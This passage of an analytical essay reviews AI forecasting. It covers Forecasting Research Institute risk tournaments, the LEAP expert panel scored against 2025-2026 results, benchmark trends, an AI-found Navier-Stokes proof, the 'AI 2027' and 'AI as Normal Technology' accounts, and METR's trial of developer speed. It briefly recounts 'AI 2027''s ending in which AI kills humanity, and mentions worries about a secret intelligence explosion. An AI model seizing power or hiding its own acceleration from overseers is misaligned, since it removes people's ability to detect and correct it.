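Even people alive in 2100 will learn little about which group was right. If humanity has died out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If no catastrophe has happened, the evidence will favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1, because their final median implied a 99.88 per cent chance of that outcome and the concerned group's implied 80 per cent.

Differences among the sceptics are even harder to check. Their lowest forecast rose from one in a billion at the start of the project to one in a million at the end, and no amount of waiting could show which number was better. This thousandfold change is by far the largest in the project on a logarithmic scale, but it is too small to see on a linear one.

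Low estimates also limit how far a crux can be expected to move a forecast. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever rising to 1 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of a 1 per cent estimate already contributes 0.1 per cent to the average. FRI therefore compares each crux with the best one possible for that person. By this standard, each participant's own best crux removed a median of 5 per cent of uncertainty in the concerned group and nearly 10 per cent among the sceptics.

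*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the more basic objection that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. It imagines a die with one face that certainly has a star and three more that might. The chance of rolling a star is then between one in six and four in six, and giving both numbers is more honest than choosing one between them. A sceptic could likewise say how much of the risk the evidence supports and how much it fails to rule out. This would suit the many participants who called their own forecasts very speculative. But a government given a range from nearly zero to 30 per cent would still face the same decision.

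The answers to the crux questions were shaky too, and careful scoring can't make cruxes reliable when people misjudge what will change their minds. FRI twice asked concerned participants how they would estimate the risk of existential catastrophe if, by 2030, there were two separate disasters in which AIs killed large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, their median estimate rose to 37 per cent. After an hour, it was 17 per cent, lower than their estimate without any disasters, presumably because some expected governments to react. Concerned participants also often predicted that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates that spring when politicians merely began to pay attention.

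The sceptics still cared about the risk, although they thought it was small. One of them, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. That seems right for modest precautions, such as testing models before release, but is much less convincing for drastic ones, such as stopping AI development for decades, where a 0.12 per cent risk and a 20 per cent risk could reasonably lead to opposite decisions.

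## Forecasts of 2024 and 2025 scored against results

Many of the questions in FRI's first two studies can't be scored for decades. Its next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks mostly about the next few years, and some of those questions had been resolved by late 2026. Benjamin Todd, one of the panellists, compared the results with the forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that nearly everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly over the previous 18 months than it did. He is mostly right about benchmarks and revenue, but there is much less evidence that people underestimated AI's effects on work.

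### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts of the kind policymakers tend to consult: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for three years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth survey, which the panel had reached by mid-2026.

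For many questions, panellists give a range as well as a best guess. The median expert, for example, expected generative AI to assist in 18 per cent of American work hours in 2030, and saw a 75 per cent chance that the figure would be at least 9 per cent. Murphy and colleagues calculate that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's stated uncertainty and the rest from disagreement among them.

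The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 per cent of comparisons and more in 21 per cent. Superforecasters were much closer to the experts. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69 per cent of cases, and where the two groups differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. The main exception was medicine, where superforecasters thought AI-discovered drugs would account for 45 per cent of sales of newly approved drugs by 2040, while experts thought 25 per cent.

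An expert's field made little difference to their forecasts. FRI made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the common belief that economists are more sceptical about AI than industry staff. But only 20 of the industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, too few to show much about the people who build the most capable models.

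In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means something like electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between them in nine months. In 2023, eight weeks of argument had hardly changed the sceptics' views, but that question was about extinction, for which a single year's progress is weaker evidence.

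### A share of votes reported as a probability

Some questions about AI have no agreed test, such as whether progress up to 2030 will have been rapid. For this question, FRI wrote descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked each panellist to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each one as the closest match to reality. FRI can then settle the question by counting the panel's votes.

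The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and 28 per cent to choose the slow one. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as chances, giving rapid progress a "23% chance". Gizmodo repeated the claim as the experts' verdict on company leaders' timelines.

The share of votes a forecaster predicts for a scenario is different from the probability they give it. Suppose Ana is certain that 23 of every 100 panellists will choose the rapid scenario, so she answers 23 per cent while being sure that most of the panel will reject it. Ben thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. He also expects an average share of 23 per cent, but only he gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance.

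Forum readers spotted this in November 2025, along with a smaller problem. Panellists could not answer "none of these", so someone might choose the rapid scenario as the nearest of the three, even if the world had fallen well short of it. FRI corrected its wording about two weeks after releasing the report. One of the forecasters admitted misdescribing the question too, so some of the answers may have been probabilities after all. The report now describes FRI's question accurately, but nobody can recover what each panellist meant by their answer.

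The spring 2026 survey used the device more carefully. It asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year if they do. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80 per cent, and their median years were 2050 and 2047 respectively. FRI's definition of AGI requires a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast year also includes the time the panel takes to agree, which could be long if its members disagree about AGI as much as other people do.

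Short summaries of the panel's findings have caused trouble more than once. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that FRI's blog post about the fifth survey left out nuance in the full report. The survey asked when AI would forecast better than superforecasters, so the company had a commercial reason to object.

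### Five forecasts and what happened

Todd has a stake in how these forecasts are scored. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, and in March 2025 he published an essay arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He joined the panel that August. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023–2026*, a forum post that tracks several forecasters, he was the only one who moved his AGI date earlier during 2025. A finding that others' forecasts were too slow therefore supports his view, though he says that his own were often too slow as well, and he publishes his misses.

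The table covers five measures:

- FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days.
- LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming, and LEAP asked about its hardest problems.
- METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 80 per cent.
- Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.
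- AI-assisted work is the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI.

| Measure | Forecasts | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | LEAP experts 75%, LEAP public 50% | End of 2030 | 41% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| | Todd 32% | End of 2026 | |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | LEAP experts 14%, Todd 23% | End of 2026 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 (sources differ) |
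| METR's 80% time horizon | LEAP experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, Todd 6 | End of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | End of 2026 | About $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI-assisted work | Most forecasters 4% | End of 2025 | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath forecasts were far too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* confirms the score at the end of 2025, and the score that Todd gives for September 2026 passed the experts' forecast more than four years early. But between those dates, in June 2026, the test's makers corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If some of those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, part of the later rise came from fixing the test. That could hardly explain a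 jump from 41 to 94 per cent, but it makes the exact size of the experts' error uncertain.

Todd gives a score of 53 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33 per cent, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon after the survey closed. Both figures equal or exceed the experts' median forecast for 2030. But the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and each problem was worth nearly seven points. A reader noticed that earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five, a much smaller advance than it appears from the scores.

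Todd says that AI reached most people's forecast for the time horizon in April 2026. FRI dates the result to 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The score passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours but was just short of the experts' 3 hours 24 minutes, with more than seven months to go. The experts started from a horizon of 1.5 hours in April, so their forecast implied doubling about every seven months, roughly the pace METR had measured from 2019 to early 2025. Todd's forecast of 6 hours implied doubling about every four months. He says that forecasters, including him at first, didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last.

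The figures for AI-assisted work are weak evidence of the panel's accuracy. FRI told panellists that the share was 2 per cent in November 2024, so their forecast of 4 per cent implied that it would double. A later version of the study behind the 2 per cent figure put the share between 1.6 and 6.6 per cent, with a midpoint of 4.1. The result, 5.7 per cent, is about 40 per cent above that midpoint. If the 4.1 and 5.7 per cent figures measure the same thing, the panel expected faster growth than occurred, and its forecast was too low only because it started from the wrong figure.

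### Why steady progress looks sudden

Todd thinks he also went wrong by reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. A score can't go above 100 per cent, so it can't grow steadily for ever. Researchers often assume instead that the odds of success grow steadily. If a model solves a fraction p of the problems, its odds are p/(1 − p), and steady progress means that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt

where t is time and a and b are constants. This is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted in percentages.

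Suppose a model starts at 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49, and the odds double every two months:

| Month | Odds | Score | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 49 | 2% | |
| 4 | 4 to 49 | 8% | 6 points |
| 8 | 16 to 49 | 25% | 17 points |
| 12 | 64 to 49 | 57% | 32 points |
| 16 | 256 to 49 | 84% | 27 points |
| 20 | 1,024 to 49 | 95% | 11 points |

The odds in the second column quadruple every four months, so their growth rate is constant. But someone who extended the first four months in a straight line would expect a score of about 30 per cent at month 20 instead of 95. Near the top of the curve, people may overestimate progress instead, because someone who has just watched a score gain 32 points may expect it to reach 100 in a few more months.

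FrontierMath scores followed roughly this shape, rising from 2 per cent in late 2024 to 41 a year later and 94 by September 2026. The rise can't have been perfectly smooth, because OpenAI reported 24 per cent for its o3 model within weeks of the first score. The logistic scale explains why a forecaster might miss a rise like this, but it doesn't show that the rise would continue. Scores on many benchmarks stay near zero for years, and the curve is obvious only once they begin to climb.

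### An open problem, expected in 2054

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematical research. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Examples include the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. LEAP's experts were more hopeful that year, giving a median 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, though a quarter put the chance below 30 per cent and another quarter above 81 per cent. Todd put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

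On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had solved the problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether the speed of an initially smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's proof, it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes the example in the proof, a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

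The proof is probably correct. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Brown University mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano says that the Lean code compiled as expected and that mathematicians seem to agree the result is right. A Lean check leaves little room for a mistake in the reasoning, but people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the Clay Institute asked about. The institute had not accepted the proof two days after the announcement. Its rules require publication and then at least two years for other mathematicians to find fault. In late October, Todd still said the result had not been formally validated. OpenAI says it will not claim the prize.

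Even if acceptance takes until 2029, the survey's median will have been wrong by about 25 years. It is less clear how much credit the AI deserves, because people were already close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours about results by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were themselves using AI tools. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs, and says their result concerned a related set of equations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved but called the result "not without controversy".

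If the agents did benefit from human work, the result would still count under LEAP's question, which allows for substantial assistance. It would be weaker evidence against someone who doubted that AI could solve such a problem alone. Mathematicians have also learned little from the 166-page paper so far. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. That matters for deciding what AI can contribute to mathematics, but the forecasts were only about whether AI would find a proof.

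This was not the first open problem that AI had solved, which matters because a single problem that was already close to being solved would be weak evidence of a general change. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI solved a problem posed by the mathematician Will Brian. He had published it as a conjecture with Paul Larson in 2019 and had since tried several times to prove it, without success. He rated it only moderately interesting. Todd writes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of more important problems.

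Hardly anyone had forecast this. Todd names Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, as one of the few who did, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". If the proof stands, Marcus was wrong. Most of the panel would have been nearer to his view than to Schmidt's, and so was Todd, who admits he had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and new discoveries. But a forecast of 7 per cent by the end of 2027 still allowed for a possibility that Marcus had dismissed.

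### What company leaders said

Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, less so than their reputation suggests. He thinks anyone who took their forecasts for the next six months and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done pretty well.

AI company leaders' best-known forecasts for 2025 failed. In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed. Amodei said in October that it had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it works with, but his original forecast had no such limit, and outsiders could not check the claim. Elon Musk said in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce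 that year and materially change what companies produce. The Ledger marks both as missed, although "increasingly likely" and "might" are too vague to score as probabilities.

Altman did better in June 2025, when he wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights. If a proof that mathematicians had failed to find counts as a novel insight, his forecast was correct, and impressive compared with a survey median of 2054. The only correct forecast in the Ledger was also about mathematics, but it came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who does not run a company. He had bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

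Several of the leaders' boldest forecasts cannot be scored yet. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Altman expected AGI before President Trump leaves office in January 2029.

Two leaders, Amodei and Altman, overestimated how much ordinary work AI would do by the dates they gave, while the researchers predicted a proof decades too late. Todd's rule of tripling the wait might make the forecast about code correct, but it can't do the same for Musk's, because nobody has specified what a machine would have to do to show that it is smarter than every person.

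### Output and employment

People who expected AI to have little early effect on the economy have mostly been right. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he says there have been none. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues also called the overall effects on employment small. They cited some evidence that firms were hiring fewer beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI, though a shortage of willing workers could produce the same figures.

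Building AI has affected economic output more than using it has. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman, who estimated that roughly half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025 came from the AI boom, through spending on computers, software and data centres. That spending raises GDP whether or not the machines later make anyone more productive, so someone who doubts AI's usefulness could accept Furman's estimate without changing their mind.

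This forecast was also fairly easy to get right, because employment in a large economy rarely changes much in 18 months. A forecaster could have succeeded by assuming no change, a method similar to the simple rules that most participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat. Longer-term forecasts are more informative. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 per cent in total over ten years. LEAP's median expert expects American white-collar employment to grow by 2 per cent by 2030, compared with 6.8 per cent if the past trend continued. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years.

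These three can't all be right, but none of the deadlines has passed. Even when one does, it may be hard to tell what AI caused. People with up to one year of experience made up 15 per cent of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2019 and 2023, but only 7 per cent by late 2025. LEAP's experts expect the share to stay near 7 per cent until 2040. Some blame AI and others blame the wider economy, so even if their forecast is right, they could still disagree about the cause.

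### Was almost everyone too slow?

Some people forecast benchmark results well. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the year's results, and Epoch AI scored their forecasts. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and where a score of 1 matches a human expert, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The forecasts were too low for tests of computer use (60 per cent against 72.6) and cybersecurity (62 against 82), but too high for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88 against 80.9).

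These forecasters were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted as accurately as those who expected it sooner. Someone can correctly predict large gains in test scores and still think HLMI is far away, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters. So accuracy in predicting benchmark scores gives little reason to prefer one timeline to another.

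The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI becomes more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines expect. Revenue is the best evidence against him. The 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, according to Epoch AI. Customers evidently found AI more useful than these enthusiasts had predicted, or at least expected it to become so, although revenue measures what customers pay and not how much more they produce.

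The score also depends on which questions are chosen. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all test skill at mathematics or software, so the three low forecasts are closer to one error than to three separate ones, as are those for the benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. Todd did not score LEAP's questions about self-driving taxis or electricity, where progress depends on roads, factories and power stations. The panel could easily overestimate progress in those areas even though it underestimated progress in software.

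Eighteen months is also a short time, and opinion moved in both directions during it. In the forum post that tracked AGI timelines, forecasters generally moved their dates later during 2025, but between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. If Todd had scored the forecasts at the end of 2025, when the 421 forecasters had just predicted the FrontierMath result almost exactly, his headline might have been less dramatic.

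Scoring forecasts before their deadline also exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated progress. Records can rise but not fall, so a forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 is proved too low as soon as a model beats it, but can't be proved too high until the year is over. In October 2026, some low forecasts had already been proved wrong, while the high ones couldn't yet be. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion. He thinks it may be too high, but it won't count as a miss until January.

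## "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

By late 2026 AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, yet employment had hardly changed. Two accounts from April 2025 are consistent with this, but they disagree about what comes next. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published twelve days later, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did.

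Both sides have technical knowledge. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland has an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists who study where predictions made by AI and predictions about AI go wrong.

### From automated coding to an intelligence explosion

Scott Alexander, another of the co-authors, told Patel that their first aim was to have a concrete scenario at all. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month through four steps:

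1. In early 2027 OpenBrain's AI becomes a superhuman coder, able to do any programming job that the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply.
2. Thousands of copies write the code for OpenBrain's experiments. Research speeds up, though by less than coding does, because someone still has to choose the experiments and computers still have to run them.
3. The faster research produces an AI that also chooses experiments better than the best human researchers.
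4. Copies of that AI design their own successors, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has a superintelligence.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors measure the speed with a progress multiplier, the number of months of ordinary algorithmic progress a company makes in one month. They put it at about 5 for the superhuman coder and 25 for the superhuman researcher. At 25, a company makes a year of ordinary progress in about two weeks.

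Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. Suppose AI speeds up research by 10 per cent, the better AI that results adds a further speed-up k times as large, and so on. The total is

10% × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …)

If k is one half, the total settles at 20 per cent. If k stays at 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. *AI 2027* assumes in effect that k stays high for most of a year. Alexander, who helped to write the scenario, is less sure of this. He writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that nobody knows how research proceeds when talent is far more plentiful than computing power, and that progress could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

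The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and people keep control. In the other, the AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, as Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* recounts. The four steps are about pace, not outcome, so a reader can accept them and reject either ending.

### Methods, applications and adoption

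Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three kinds of progress that people often treat as one. Methods are new techniques and models. Applications are the products that companies build with them. Adoption is people and firms changing how they work to use those products. Each moves at its own pace, and fast progress in methods is weak evidence of fast progress in applications or adoption.

Methods can improve quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks exaggerate how useful the improvement is. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Tests measure what is easy to grade, and jobs often still need people for the work that is hard to grade.

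Applications take longer because a product has to work reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which the software company Epic sold to hundreds of American hospitals. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two thirds of the cases. One of the signs it used was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its correct warnings came after the doctor had noticed the problem. Someone has to watch the tool in use to find such a fault, because training a larger model won't reveal it.

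Adoption is slowest of all. Most factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors on separate machines and retrained the workers. Radiology, where Hinton expected hospitals to stop training new specialists, is a recent case of the same delay. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish writes that the emphasis on adoption owes much to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argued in a 2024 book that a country's power depends less on inventing a technology than on spreading it through the economy.

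This account applies to the intelligence explosion as well as the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may speed up research on methods. But they think a system can learn much of what it needs to know, such as how a hospital ward or a negotiation works, only by being used in those settings, which organisations allow only gradually. On this view, k falls as soon as the loop needs knowledge from outside the laboratory.

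One answer to them is that AI may speed up its own adoption. A factory had to be rebuilt before it could use small motors, whereas an AI agent can work through the same screens and documents as the employee it assists. Alexander takes both fast and slow adoption seriously. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs, and gives it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2034. After that, he sees a 25 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs in less than three years, and a 50 per cent chance in less than ten. He compares AI with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where it was invaluable. AI has so far spread faster. Adding his two medians is not strictly valid, but it gives a rough date of the mid-2040s for AI doing half of those jobs, which is much closer to the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect than the title *AI 2027*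 suggests.

### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen set out what they had in common in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Among other things, they agreed that:

- AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but strong AGI in the near future would not be one.
- Models will soon do very well on most existing benchmarks.
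- They may nevertheless still fail at mundane tasks at the end of the decade, and strong AGI may not have arrived by then.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should not let AI make important decisions alone or control critical systems.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should be able to detect one.

If both sides expect AI to look normal until strong AGI exists, early evidence can't easily settle the dispute, because several more years of normal-looking AI would fit both accounts. The two sides differ over how soon strong AGI could arrive and how much warning anyone would get.

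The agreement on policy is more useful to a government, which can ask companies for audits or reports without deciding who is right. But the agreement doesn't cover the most drastic choice, whether to stop AI development now. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 has a strong reason to stop it, while someone who expects decades of gradual adoption has a strong reason to let it continue. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their newsletter, which they renamed AI as Normal Technology, why they find it hard to define a middle ground between the two accounts.

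### How the scenario fared

*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions, and two of its authors have graded those for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each measured quantity changed that year with how fast it changes in the scenario. Overall, progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 per cent, but they thought that was a worse guide and used the lower figure.

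The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would take 49 months, until May 2029. As more results came in, the estimated pace rose to about 75 per cent in July 2026 and to between 70 and 90 per cent in August. At 90 per cent, superintelligence would arrive in spring 2028.

The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that "AI 2027" depends chiefly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and that its authors put this speed-up at only 17 per cent of what they had predicted for early 2026. An average over many measures can hide this shortfall, because the benchmarks were only somewhat behind schedule, while the speed-up that should later make everything accelerate had barely started.

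Meanwhile the authors' own dates moved in both directions:

| Time of forecast | What the forecasters expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Automated coding in 2027 in the scenario, somewhat later in their own median forecasts |
| End of 2025 | Automated coding in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (their published model); superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coding in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
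| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates; Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (all of them) |

The rows cover more than one event. An automated coder, by their definition, is an AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep. To keep a superhuman AI researcher, the company would also give up its human researchers.

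In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four reasons for moving their dates in April. Three concerned measurements of METR's time horizon, including Kokotajlo's new estimate that it doubled every 4 months instead of every 5.5. The fourth was a judgement about how long the time horizon must be for coding to count as automated. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling time, lowering the requirement brings the date forward by about six months, which is over a third of the total move.

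Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon amounts to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extend that trend.

The biggest forecast change followed METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if METR was right, AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given this kind of acceleration only about a 4 per cent chance.

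A forecaster can reasonably move dates later and then earlier if the evidence moved that way. But the speed-up was at 17 per cent of the forecast early in the year and five months ahead of it in November, and that change needs explaining. Some of it is real, some comes from unreleased models that METR had seen and the public had not, and some comes from using a different method. When something happens that a forecaster gave a 4 per cent chance, it is reasonable to check the measurement before revising the forecast. Lifland and his colleagues published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

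### Capability, diffusion and take-off

For the RAND Corporation, where Dreyfus once judged the first AI programmes, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, divide the dispute over timelines into three cruxes. The two accounts of April 2025 answer them differently:

| Crux | Question | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|---|
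| Capability | Will larger versions of today's systems be enough for AGI? | Yes, with help from AI-assisted research | Probably not without much experience of real use |
| Diffusion | How fast will AI change the economy once it is capable? | Within a few years | Over decades |
| Take-off | Once AI can do AI research, how fast will it improve? | Within months | Gradually |

How capable AI will become and how quickly it will be adopted are separate questions, so a person can be optimistic about one and doubtful about the other. Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics", who may expect very capable AI soon but still put economic transformation in the 2040s or later. LeCun is doubtful about capability, and his doubt doesn't depend on a view about adoption.

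Defining terms removes some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They did not run an experiment to show this, and they disclose that language models wrote the first draft of their text, which people then checked and revised. But their observation fits the expert panel described earlier, where knowing a person's field hardly helped to predict their forecasts. It also fits the two groups compared here, who read the same papers and cite the same METR charts.

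New evidence arrives faster on take-off than on the other two cruxes, because AI companies can already observe how much AI helps their own researchers. The easiest way to find out is to ask the researchers, but a 2025 trial by METR showed that such self-reports can be unreliable.

### What developers believed about their own speed

METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 jobs that their projects needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. A typical job took about two hours. For each job, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a program for writing code with an AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour and had them record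 their screens.

Assigning jobs at random, instead of people, meant that METR compared each developer with himself or herself. It also removed the temptation to use AI only on the easy jobs. Before the trial METR asked the developers, as well as outside experts in economics and machine learning, how much AI would change the time per job, and afterwards it asked the developers again:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time per job with AI |
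|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The true slowdown was plausibly between about 2 and 39 per cent, but a large speed-up was very unlikely. All three groups got the direction wrong, and the people who did the work still got it wrong after finishing.

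A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. To believe that AI had saved 20 per cent, a developer must have thought that the same job would have taken about 149 minutes without it. Developers saw how long each job took, but not how long it would have taken the other way. They therefore lacked the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein's condition requires, even though they had used their tools every day and knew their projects thoroughly. Waiting for an assistant and correcting its output may also feel easier than writing code, and people can mistake less effort for less time.

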